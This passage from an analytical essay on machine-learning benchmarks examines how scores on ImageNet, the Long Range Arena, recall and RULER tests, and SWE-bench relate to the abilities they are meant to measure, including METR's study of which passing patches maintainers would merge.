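A separate worry was that after years of reusing the same test images, researchers might have ended up with designs that suited those images in particular, which would have inflated their scores.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded during a similar period to Flickr, the image-hosting site that the original team had used. They gave online workers nearly the same instructions and mixed original images in with the new ones. Workers selected the original images 71 per cent of the time on average, and the researchers chose 10,000 new images with a similar average of 73 per cent.

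Every system did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed.

| System | Accuracy, original images (%) | Accuracy, new images (%) | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (before deep learning) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 65 | 65 |

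Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

The adaptivity gap is the part of a system's score on the old images that comes from years of tuning on them. The distribution gap arises if the new images are harder on average. Sampling error comes from chance variation in which images were selected, and with 10,000 images it is about one percentage point in either direction.

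For a single system, nobody can tell the first two parts apart. Across many systems it is possible, because later ones come after more rounds of tuning and should owe more to it. If tuning explained the drop, each extra point on the old images would bring less than a point on the new ones. The fitted line was

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2,

so each point brought slightly more than a point. ResNet-152 led AlexNet by 21.8 points on the old images and by 23.0 on the new.

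This is strong evidence against the usual account of overfitting to a reused test set. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't rule out one form of overfitting, in which tuning might have inflated every score by about the same amount without affecting the slope. They thought the drop was more likely caused by harder images. When they picked the images that workers had ticked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original instead of 11.8 below. Beyer and colleagues cite later work that traced the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication selected its images.

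The slope of 1.11 is compatible with the 0.51 that Beyer and colleagues found because the two studies changed different things. Recht's group used new images with the old way of labelling, and Beyer's group used the old images with new labels. A network that has learned to label pictures of uniforms "pickelhaube" keeps its advantage on new photographs if people label them in the same way. The networks had not memorised the test images, but that does not settle whether they had learned to recognise the objects.

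### ImageNot

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed the method of building the dataset as well as the images. They wanted a dataset that matched ImageNet in size, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 images each, but was otherwise as different as possible. They chose nouns that ImageNet does not use, such as "cleats" and "batter". A program then selected images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web, by comparing the captions with dictionary definitions. No person checked the results, and many of the labels are wrong. ImageNot and ImageNet look so different that a network trained to tell them apart was right 97 per cent of the time.

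Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine network designs, AlexNet through ConvNeXt (2022), from scratch on ImageNot. They set limits on tuning in advance and gave every design the same budget, because an experimenter who knows how the designs rank on ImageNet might unconsciously keep adjusting the training until the same ranking appears.

The nine designs finished in the same order as on ImageNet, which is very unlikely to be chance, since nine items can be ordered in 362,880 ways. Scores were much lower, with AlexNet at about 40 per cent instead of 57 and the best design, EfficientNetV2, at about 60 instead of 85. But EfficientNetV2 scored about one and a half times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet on one dataset closely tracked the same ratio on the other, with a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

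Salaudeen and Hardt infer that if the field had competed on ImageNot all along, it would have greeted the same designs as breakthroughs. If they are right, ImageNet's wrong labels did little to undermine its main use, which was ranking designs, because they lowered every design's score without changing which was better. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite similar evidence from a 2019 comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, in which 16 networks ranked in nearly the same order on other image-classification tasks as on ImageNet.

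### What the networks looked at

A reliable ranking of networks does not show that they recognise objects in the way people assumed. In the mid-2010s, the usual explanation was that convolutional networks, the kind that dominated ImageNet, detect edges, combine them into parts such as wheels, and combine the parts into objects such as cars.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, had people and networks sort pictures into 16 categories. Each picture combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16.

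Networks could score well on ImageNet while making little use of shape. A network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of almost any object, still included the right label in its five guesses 70.0 per cent of the time. Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the right label. ResNet-50 trained on these images classified by shape 81 per cent of the time and coped better with nearly every kind of distortion they tried. Its top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet was 60.2 per cent, compared with 76.1 for the standard version, so a developer choosing by ImageNet score would have rejected it. A network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones scored 76.7 per cent, slightly better than the standard version. Training on repainted images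 could therefore improve the ImageNet score, but somebody had to think of it first.

The networks may have relied on something other than texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue that forcing networks to choose between two cues confounds the measurement. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and found that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, though newer designs and training methods greatly reduce this dependence. On either account, the older networks relied heavily on local detail. They also found that the important cue varies by field, with medical-imaging models relying more on colour and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture.

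This may be one reason why progress on ImageNet has not always helped in practice. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57 to 83 per cent and adapted each to six tasks that specialists had assembled for practical use. Each task has its own measure, which the researchers scaled from 0 to 100. The table covers the networks with ImageNet accuracies above 70 per cent.

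| Task | Gain for each 10 points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land from satellite images | 0.0 |

A flat line can also mean that a task is nearly solved, so Fang and colleagues compared some of their results with the winning entries in public competitions. For eye disease, the winner scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with clinicians. ResNet-50 reached 0.896 with extra data and more varied training images, and the deeper ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. There was still room for improvement, but the stronger ImageNet architecture did not raise the score.

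The earlier studies that found consistent transfer had used pictures from the web. Fang and colleagues found that all 12 datasets in Kornblith's 2019 comparison came from there. ImageNot has different classes and labels from ImageNet, but it also consists of pictures that people put online with a caption, and models must still choose one label out of 1,000.

### Rankings and levels

Moritz Hardt, who co-authored ImageNot, draws a general lesson from these results in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, written ahead of his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025). He grants that the usual complaints against benchmarks are all true, but argues that benchmarks have worked anyway because their "primary scientific export" is the ranking of models. The accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to the next. Freiesleben and Zezulka,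 who assessed ImageNet's validity step by step, reach much the same conclusion.

On this view, ImageNet supports the claim that ResNet is better than VGG, but not the claim that ResNet is better than people. The second claim depends on comparing ResNet's error rate of 3.57 per cent with a human rate of 5 per cent on one set of unusually easy photographs. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt rebuilt ImageNet by searching captions alone, and networks trained on the original did significantly worse on the new version. They explain that choosing images by looking at them, as the original workers did, favours stereotypical examples. On ObjectNet, a test set with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, standard networks score 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet.

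However, the argument for rankings has a gap because Salaudeen and Hardt chose their nine architectures for popularity, and these designs had become popular largely by doing well on ImageNet. The experiment shows that a different dataset would have ranked these architectures in the same order, but not whether it would have led researchers to keep a design they dropped or try one that nobody tried. BLEU had a similar problem once the rule-based systems it underrated were no longer being compared.

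There is some evidence about designs that did not win. Recht's study included one, a Fisher-vector system, which came last on both sets of images, although the researchers' version performed well below the published standard. Tuggener and colleagues (2021) come closer to the experiment that is needed in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* They sampled 500 convolutional designs, rather than using the famous ones, and trained each from scratch on several datasets. The designs' ranking on pictures of insects agreed strongly with their ranking on ImageNet. On two other datasets, Powerline and Natural, the correlation was strongly negative, and some of the best ImageNet designs did extremely badly.

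That result also has weaknesses. Fang and colleagues note that the study used its computing budget to test many designs, while their own study tuned a few extensively, and that agreement with ImageNet was higher when the networks were first trained on ImageNet. Powerline and Natural also agreed poorly with other datasets, so they may just be unusual. Still, sampling designs gave much less reassuring results than comparing well-known ones, and all 500 sampled designs belonged to the same broad family.

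Rankings are even less stable between different kinds of system. Volkov and colleagues compared EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, with Gemma 4, a general-purpose model that handles both text and images. On whole photographs, EVA-02 led by 91.4 per cent to 75.4. When the researchers cut out each labelled object and showed it alone, Gemma 4 led by 59.7 per cent to 58.0. When they restored as much of the surroundings as they could without including another labelled object, EVA-02 led again, by 77.8 per cent to an estimated 65.8. Which model is better at recognising objects therefore depends on how much of the scene counts as part of the object. Hardt himself does not expect the stability of the ImageNet years to extend to language models, partly because nobody controls how much training each model gets on similar tasks.

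### What classifying an image means now

Volkov and colleagues write that image classification is "canonically defined as assigning a single label" from a fixed set. One of their examples is a photograph of a barbershop that also contains a television, a vase and two clocks. A system that answers "barbershop" has classified the photograph perfectly by that definition, but the same answer would be incomplete under PASCAL's rules if all those things were classes in the contest. The working test is meant to detect this kind of disagreement.

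ImageNet is only partly responsible. MNIST and other datasets with one label per image are older, and Freiesleben and Zezulka describe the format as established practice. Researchers also kept working on finding all the objects in a picture, which they called detection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that covered both classification and detection. Detection also had its own contests and plenty of people working on it, unlike comprehension at the primary school, which became an optional extra once reading meant speed.

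## Sequence models and the Long Range Arena

Vision networks kept their ranking when ImageNot replaced all the pictures. For networks that process long sequences, three researchers used the same Long Range Arena data but changed the training, and a 32-point lead almost disappeared.

These networks were alternatives to the Transformer, the design behind most language models. A Transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its central operation, attention, compares each token with every other token and weights each pair, so the network can draw on any part of the text. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about a million comparisons, and one of 16,000 tokens takes about 256 million. When generating text, the network must also keep in memory data about every earlier token.

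A state space model reads the sequence in order and keeps only a fixed-size list of numbers, the state. The best known is S4, which Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, introduced. In simplified form, with input u, state x and output y at step k,

xₖ = A xₖ₋₁ + B uₖ and yₖ = C xₖ.

Each step costs the same however long the sequence is, and S4 generated text about 60 times faster than a comparable Transformer. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

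yₖ = CB uₖ + CAB uₖ₋₁ + CA²B uₖ₋₂ + …

The weight on a past input therefore depends on how many steps ago it came, not on what it was. The choice of A matters a great deal, because repeated multiplication can shrink the weight on old inputs to almost nothing. Replacing a random A with one derived from a theory of memory had raised an earlier model's accuracy on MNIST digits, read pixel by pixel, from 60 to 98 per cent.

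### Six tasks without pretraining

By 2020 researchers had proposed many kinds of attention that needed less computation, but they had tested nearly every one on a different set of tasks. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) offered a common benchmark.

| Task | What the model must work out | Length |
|---|---|---|
| ListOps | The value of nested operations on digits, such as MAX and MEDIAN | up to 2,000 |
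| Text | Whether a film review is positive, reading it character by character | up to 4,000 |
| Retrieval | Whether a citation links two research papers | 4,000 each |
| Image | Which of ten things a small grey picture shows, reading it pixel by pixel | 1,024 |
| Pathfinder | Whether a dashed line joins two points in a picture | 1,024 |
| Path-X | The same, in a larger picture | 16,384 |

Every model had to learn each task from scratch, using only that task's labelled examples. Language models normally go through pretraining first, learning to predict missing or upcoming words in a large collection of text. Tay and colleagues declared pretraining "out of scope" because it was expensive and because earlier papers had confused its benefits with those of the architecture.

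A long-range dependency is a link between distant parts of a sequence, such as a clue in a novel's first chapter that explains an arrest in the last. To show that their tasks involved such links, Tay and colleagues measured the average distance between a token and the tokens it attended to in their best ordinary Transformer. They called this the "required attention span", and it was high. But it shows only which tokens one model attended to, and those tokens may not have contained the information needed for the task. Tay and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a better model might manage with shorter distances.

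The ordinary Transformer averaged 54.4 per cent on the first five tasks, and the best of the more efficient models averaged 55.0. No model did better than chance on Path-X. With scores this close, the ranking was unstable, and *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) showed that the top three often changed depending on which tasks were counted.

### S4 and its successors

S4 averaged 86.1 per cent across the six tasks. The Transformer averaged 53.7, counting Path-X as 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing, and the best earlier average was 59.4. On Path-X, S4 scored 96.4 per cent. But on ordinary English, in a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next word, was 20.95, slightly worse than a Transformer's 20.51.

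New designs followed, and their inventors presented them largely through their Arena scores. Smith, Warrington and Linderman (2022), in *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling*, reported 87.4 per cent for S5, and MEGA, which combines attention with a moving average, reached 88.2. As late as 2025, *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing* altered Mamba, a state space model popular for language, to improve its Arena results, and added that its language performance had not suffered.

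### Pretraining on the task's own data

Meanwhile, pretrained Transformers were summarising documents and completing computer code, tasks that also involve links between distant parts of a text. Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, suspected that the Arena's training rule explained the conflict. They first trained each network to predict hidden or upcoming parts of a task's inputs, then trained it on the labels. This "self-pretraining" used no data from outside the task.

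| Model | Average from scratch (%) | Average after self-pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, original size | 53.7 | 81.8 |
| Transformer, larger, with newer position encoding | 74.3 | 86.2 |
| S4 | 86.1 | 86.8 |

S4 led the original Transformer by 32.4 points and the larger one by 11.8, but the lead shrank to about half a point when S4 and the Transformer were both self-pretrained. Longer training does not explain the Transformer's remaining gain, because Amos and colleagues still found large improvements when self-pretraining and training from scratch had the same computing budget. Much of the published lead therefore came from a weak baseline. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) likewise found that a better position encoding, which tells the network where each token is in the sequence, raised Transformers far above their published scores on the Arena's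 language tasks, but not on its visual ones.

A network trained from scratch on a few tens of thousands of labelled examples has to learn which parts of a sequence are relevant to each other. S4 has a helpful assumption built in, since its weights vary smoothly with distance. A Transformer has to learn something similar, and it can do so during self-pretraining. The original ranking was accurate for networks without pretraining. Applying it to pretrained language models also assumed that the order would stay the same, but the order changed. ImageNot doesn't contradict this, because Salaudeen and Hardt changed the data but still trained every network from scratch.

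*Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues, 2021) had already shown that models with similar Arena scores could perform very differently on other long texts. Xiong and colleagues tuned eight kinds of attention that need less computation than full attention on the Arena's three language tasks, and all of them averaged between 59 and 62 per cent. Performer, which approximates full attention, scored 61.0, and a simple design that uses only nearby blocks of text scored 61.4. The researchers then pretrained large versions on long documents and tested them on questions about such documents, scoring answers by their overlap with the correct ones. Performer scored 31.9 and the simple design scored 72.9.

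S4 still needed less computation than the Transformer. Self-pretraining raised S4's accuracy from 67.8 to 87.1 per cent on a version of Path-X with 65,536 pixels, which required too much computation for the Transformer.

### How local the long-range tasks were

Zimerman and Wolf (2023), in *On the Long Range Abilities of Transformers*, narrowed the gap another way, by making attention smoother and more focused on nearby symbols. The improvement is odd, because the benchmark is meant to test how well models relate distant symbols.

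Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, explained why. They trained networks whose layers could combine only neighbouring symbols. For film reviews, the smallest version had four layers, each covering two characters to either side, so it could relate characters at most eight places apart. It classified 89.0 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 90.4 per cent for MEGA. A version covering three characters to either side per layer reached 90.6 per cent. A short phrase like "waste of time" is often enough to classify a review. On matching research papers, the smallest version scored within one percentage point of MEGA.

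Miralles-González and colleagues conclude that small windows nearly match the best results on all the tasks they tried, but this is too strong for Pathfinder. With a window of 30 pixels to either side in each layer, their network scored 72.3 per cent on that task, compared with 96.0 for MEGA and 50 for guessing. Some of the Arena's tasks did involve longer-range dependencies.

Tay and colleagues had wanted to know how well architectures "reason in long-context scenarios". A network that relates characters eight places apart plainly doesn't do that, yet it scores near the top on a long-range task. In 2023, Zimerman and Wolf described Transformers as "sub-optimal" on long-range tasks, while Amos and colleagues called pretrained Transformers remarkable at them and gave summarisation as an example. For part of the field, "long-range" had come to mean what the Arena scored. This is fairly strong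 evidence of redefinition, though limited to one research community and a few years, during which developers of large language models kept using Transformers.

### Key-value recall

Arena scores did little to explain why S4 and its relatives still trailed on language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) looked for the reason with much smaller tests. In one, associative recall, a model is given pairs of keys and values and must supply the matching value when a key appears again. A simplified S4 scored 86.0 per cent and attention scored 100. The paper then introduced H3, a layer designed for such tasks, which scored 99.8.

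Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, found that H3 and similar designs still lagged behind attention models on real text. They traced 82 per cent of the gap, on average, to words that a model could have recalled from earlier in the passage, such as "Rice" after a second "Tim" in an article about Tim Rice. These made up only 6.4 per cent of the tokens. An attention model with 70 million parameters predicted these words better than a rival design with 1.4 billion.

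The old recall test had become too easy, since it had one query, in a fixed place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues replaced it with a version that has many queries. Suppose the model reads

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

and must then complete

A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

The answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. Attention can find the earlier A and copy what followed it. This is harder for a model with one fixed weight for each distance, because the answer for A is nine places back and the answer for B is fifteen. Such a model also has to keep all five pairs in its state, because any of them could be needed later. In the experiments, attention solved the task at every length with a network of constant width, while the other models needed wider networks for longer sequences.

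Results on the new test suggested fixing the problem by keeping most of the low-compute layers and adding a few with attention. A low-compute network of about 350 million parameters reached a perplexity of 8.59 on real text with three attention layers, compared with 11.01 without them and 9.44 for a Transformer of similar size.

Such hybrids are now common, and researchers use recall tests to help design them. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that the proportion of attention layers mattered for recall but hardly at all for language modelling, so in practice the recall score determines the proportion. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) supports its design with theory and with artificial tests of recall and of tracking changes. The first result in *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) comes from a many-query recall test, on which the new design averaged 90.3 per cent in one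 setting and its predecessor 57.3. Researchers also adapt the test to their designs. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) adds a version where a key's value depends on a context symbol, although other recurrent models also nearly solved it once their states were large enough.

### What recall scores predict

Pretraining a language model is slow and expensive, while a recall test needs only a tiny network. *Retrievit* (2026) defends such tests as a way to try out architectures quickly and learn their basic limits. Arora and colleagues' hybrids show how a small test can lead to an improvement on real text. Later studies of language models are consistent with this view. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids the attention layers look things up, while the other layers help determine what to look up. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which compares artificial pretraining tasks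 with training at scale, concludes that models need attention to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back.

A recall score is a less reliable forecast for a particular model. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, studied linear attention, a variant of attention that uses less computation and has a fixed-size state. A single layer trained specifically for recall retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. Ordinary training on text did not reliably produce the same ability, perhaps because only 1.7 per cent of the tokens required recall. As on the Arena, the result depended on the training as well as the architecture.

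The gap between the models also depended on the question. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers in some documents so that a model could not answer correctly from its training alone. When asked the original questions, a Transformer gave the new answer 16.4 per cent of the time and a linear-attention model 14.4 per cent. When the prompt instead contained the four words that came just before the answer, the figures were 73.8 and 60.3 per cent. The weakness found by the recall test was real, but it barely showed on ordinary questions.

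### From one needle to RULER

A language model's context is the text it can take in at once, and developers advertise its maximum length in tokens. The usual check on that length is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a tester hides a sentence in a long filler text and asks the model to find it. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) describes the test as retrieving "one salient key-value association", which makes it associative recall with a single pair.

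RULER, a benchmark from 2024, is harder. According to *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026), it has 13 tasks, and eight are variations on the needle-in-a-haystack test. The others involve tracing variables, finding frequent words and answering questions. For most tasks, the score is the share of correct answers that appear as exact strings in the output. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) uses RULER to support a claim about contexts of a million tokens. At 524,000 tokens and above, one question-answering task needed more distracting paragraphs than its source contained, so the paragraphs repeated.

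A model can score well on RULER and poorly on other benchmarks. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 98.6 per cent on a selection of RULER tasks, but 36.5 on LongBench and 31.8 on LongBench-v2, which use more realistic documents. The scales differ, so the gap does not measure lost ability. Still, near-perfect retrieval does not guarantee that a model can use what it retrieves.

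NoLiMa keeps the needle but removes most of the words it shares with the question, so the model has to infer how the two are connected instead of matching text. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that an experimental model with full attention scored 89.4 on RULER at 32,000 tokens and 49.7 on the company's version of NoLiMa.

### Two companies with opposite conclusions

Xiaomi used these tests to choose an architecture. In MiMo-V2-Flash, most layers can attend only to the last 128 tokens, and about one in five attends to the full context. The company compared experimental hybrids with a model that had full attention throughout. The hybrid with 128-token windows matched or beat full attention on all four long-context tests. A hybrid with 512-token windows tied with the 128-token one on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but scored only 38.5 on NoLiMa, a long-context test.

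MiniMax, another Chinese developer, instead chose full attention for its M2 model. Its earlier hybrid had looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks, including LongBench, but was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning at a larger scale. Haohai Sun, who led pretraining for M2, describes this in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* under the heading "Goodhart's Law in Action". Sun writes that the team then built new proxy measures for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but did not know whether the match would hold at a still larger scale.

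MiniMax (2026) later published a comparison with hybrids that use sliding windows.

| Test | Full attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, several needles, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several needles, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating into English from material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

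After further training, full attention also won five of seven agent tests, in which models carry out tasks over many steps. The hybrid won the other two, so recall did not predict every result in use. RULER's 32,000-token tests alone would have shown no difference between the two models.

Xiaomi compared architectures only up to 32,000 tokens, which may be one reason the companies disagree. Another possible reason is that MiniMax converted a model that had already begun training with full attention, while Xiaomi trained its hybrids from the start. Sun suspects that the patterns a model uses to look things up form early and are hard to change. Xiaomi's finished model also beat larger full-attention models on LongBench-v2, though those models differed from it in many ways besides attention. MiniMax is still pursuing designs that need less computation. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that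 MiniMax's upcoming M3 would use sparse attention, which compares only some pairs of tokens.

### What "long context" covers now

In some technical reports, "long context" now means a score on retrieval tests. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) compares mixtures of full attention and a more efficient kind that works on summaries. It says that one mixture "significantly reduces long-context performance" and gives the RULER average, 78.72, as the evidence. In the same passage, it calls the loss one of "long-context retrieval", as if the two terms were interchangeable.

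In 2020, Tay and colleagues described a long-context model as one that should be able to reason over its input. By that description, the Qwen model that scored 98.6 on RULER would have a much weaker claim to be called a long-context model. Usage is not uniform, however. Xiaomi reports nearly 100 per cent success at "long-context retrieval" up to 256,000 tokens and tests "long-context reasoning" separately. MiniMax counts agent tasks among its long-context evaluations. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) keeps the input length fixed and varies the spacing between relevant facts, which a test with one needle cannot do. The narrower meaning has become common in some design work, where a single average is convenient for choosing between architectures, but it has not replaced the older one.

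## Software engineering and SWE-bench

Retrieval tests such as RULER are artificial, because finding a sentence in filler text isn't useful work. SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI programming, takes its tasks from faults that users reported in real software and programmers then fixed. A high score therefore looks like a direct measurement of useful work, and for about two years developers routinely quoted their SWE-bench scores when they released new language models.

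### How a bug report becomes a task

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Someone who finds a bug in an open-source project opens an *issue* describing it. A programmer with a fix submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for the code, review the proposal and decide whether to merge it. A good pull request usually includes tests, short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.

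Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this routine into a benchmark, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each fix, and kept only the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it.

A model receives the text of the issue and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, on average 438,000 lines. It doesn't see the tests. It writes a patch, which is a file that lists the lines to change. The scoring program applies the patch, then runs one set of tests to check that the bug is gone and another to check that everything else still works. If all the tests pass, the model has "resolved" the issue. The best model in the original experiments, Claude 2, resolved 1.96 per cent of the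 issues.

Jimenez and colleagues warned that passing tests does not guarantee reliable code, because models' solutions were often less thorough, efficient or readable than people's. In the examples they read closely, the models solved only the stated problem and paid little attention to the project's style. The human fixes often also improved the code's structure, which prevented later problems.

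### The 500 verified tasks

Many of the hidden tests were unfair. One issue reported that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored a setting called "copy". To pass, a patch had to display a warning with the exact wording the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company and the benchmark's creators removed flawed tasks from SWE-bench. They had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers labelled each task, and it was dropped if any of them saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for tests that might fail a valid solution. In all, the screening removed 68.3 per cent. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many of the long ones as it could. Its GPT-4o model scored 16 per cent on the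 original benchmark and 33.2 per cent on the new one.

SWE-bench Verified was fairer but covered a narrow part of programming. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that 87 per cent of the tasks are bug fixes and that nearly half come from the web framework Django. The annotators estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39 per cent of the tasks and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52 per cent. Brand and Denain attribute this to how the tasks were selected, since merged changes that come with tests tend to be small and isolated, and the screening removed issues whose scope was unclear. Software engineering also includes working out what a customer wants, which is hard to cover with hidden tests written in advance.

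### From passing tests to software engineering

With SWE-bench, "can do software engineering" gradually came to mean "makes the hidden tests pass". OpenAI said in its 2024 announcement that if the tests for the bug pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". A year later, *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) described resolving issues as the de facto standard for judging the "capability and usefulness" of coding agents.

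*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that SWE-bench requires the "full software engineering workflow", which it lists as reading the issue, exploring the code, finding the bug, fixing it and verifying the fix. The list omits system design and long-term maintenance. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers, and calls SWE-bench the most direct evidence of what agents can do. But reviewers are there partly to catch what tests miss, so a score based on tests is poor evidence that a project can do without reviewers.

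Buyers relied on the same scores. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) describes them as a regular feature of sales decks and executive briefings, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores were a routine part of choosing a model.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of whether patches that pass the tests are acceptable fixes. Four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects (scikit-learn, the documentation generator Sphinx and the testing tool pytest) reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 of the 500 issues. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Of the patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see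 whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or asked for changes and gave a reason.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would score 50 per cent. METR counted patches that failed the hidden tests as rejected. That seems reasonable, because the 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

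After the adjustment, acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The standard error does not include the uncertainty in the human acceptance rate, which could easily be off by ten points because it is based on 47 patches. Even if the true rate were 58 per cent instead of 68, the gap would be about 20 points.

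Some rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem at all. Models that differed in these respects scored almost the same on the hidden tests. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 issues, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

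METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the standard error is 5.5 and the difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level. Among models that led the field when they were released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On the scikit-learn issues, acceptance by maintainers improved faster than the automated score.

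METR does not present the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor normally revises a patch after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The chance to revise probably matters a good deal, since Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that agents' pull requests succeed when the agents respond to reviewers and converge on what the reviewers want. The reviews were also somewhat unrealistic. The issues were old, the maintainers might have recognised some of the human fixes, and they lacked the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. METR also told the maintainers not to mind if a patch came without new tests, which favoured the models.

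METR points out that maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes more of the code. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) found that reviews had become faster, less detailed and more permissive, even in projects without agents. A higher acceptance rate in future would therefore not necessarily mean better patches.

### Two verdicts on one patch

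Under the benchmark's definition, all 265 patches that passed the tests resolved their issues, but the maintainers judged that many did not, or did so in a way the project could not use. The working test for redefinition is meant to detect this kind of disagreement. Jimenez and colleagues' 2023 remarks show that the wider idea of a good fix existed before the benchmark became successful.

"Resolved" still has the technical meaning that Jimenez and colleagues gave it in the first SWE-bench paper, but people came to infer more from it. *The End of Code Review* and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* treat resolving issues as a measure of agents' general engineering ability. A year earlier, Brand and Denain described the same scores as evidence about small, well-defined bug fixes in familiar Python projects. Deng and colleagues called issue resolution the standard, but also listed readability, security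 and sound design among the things that future tests should measure. The evidence of redefinition is therefore moderate for marketing and part of the research literature, and weak for the people who build and study these benchmarks.

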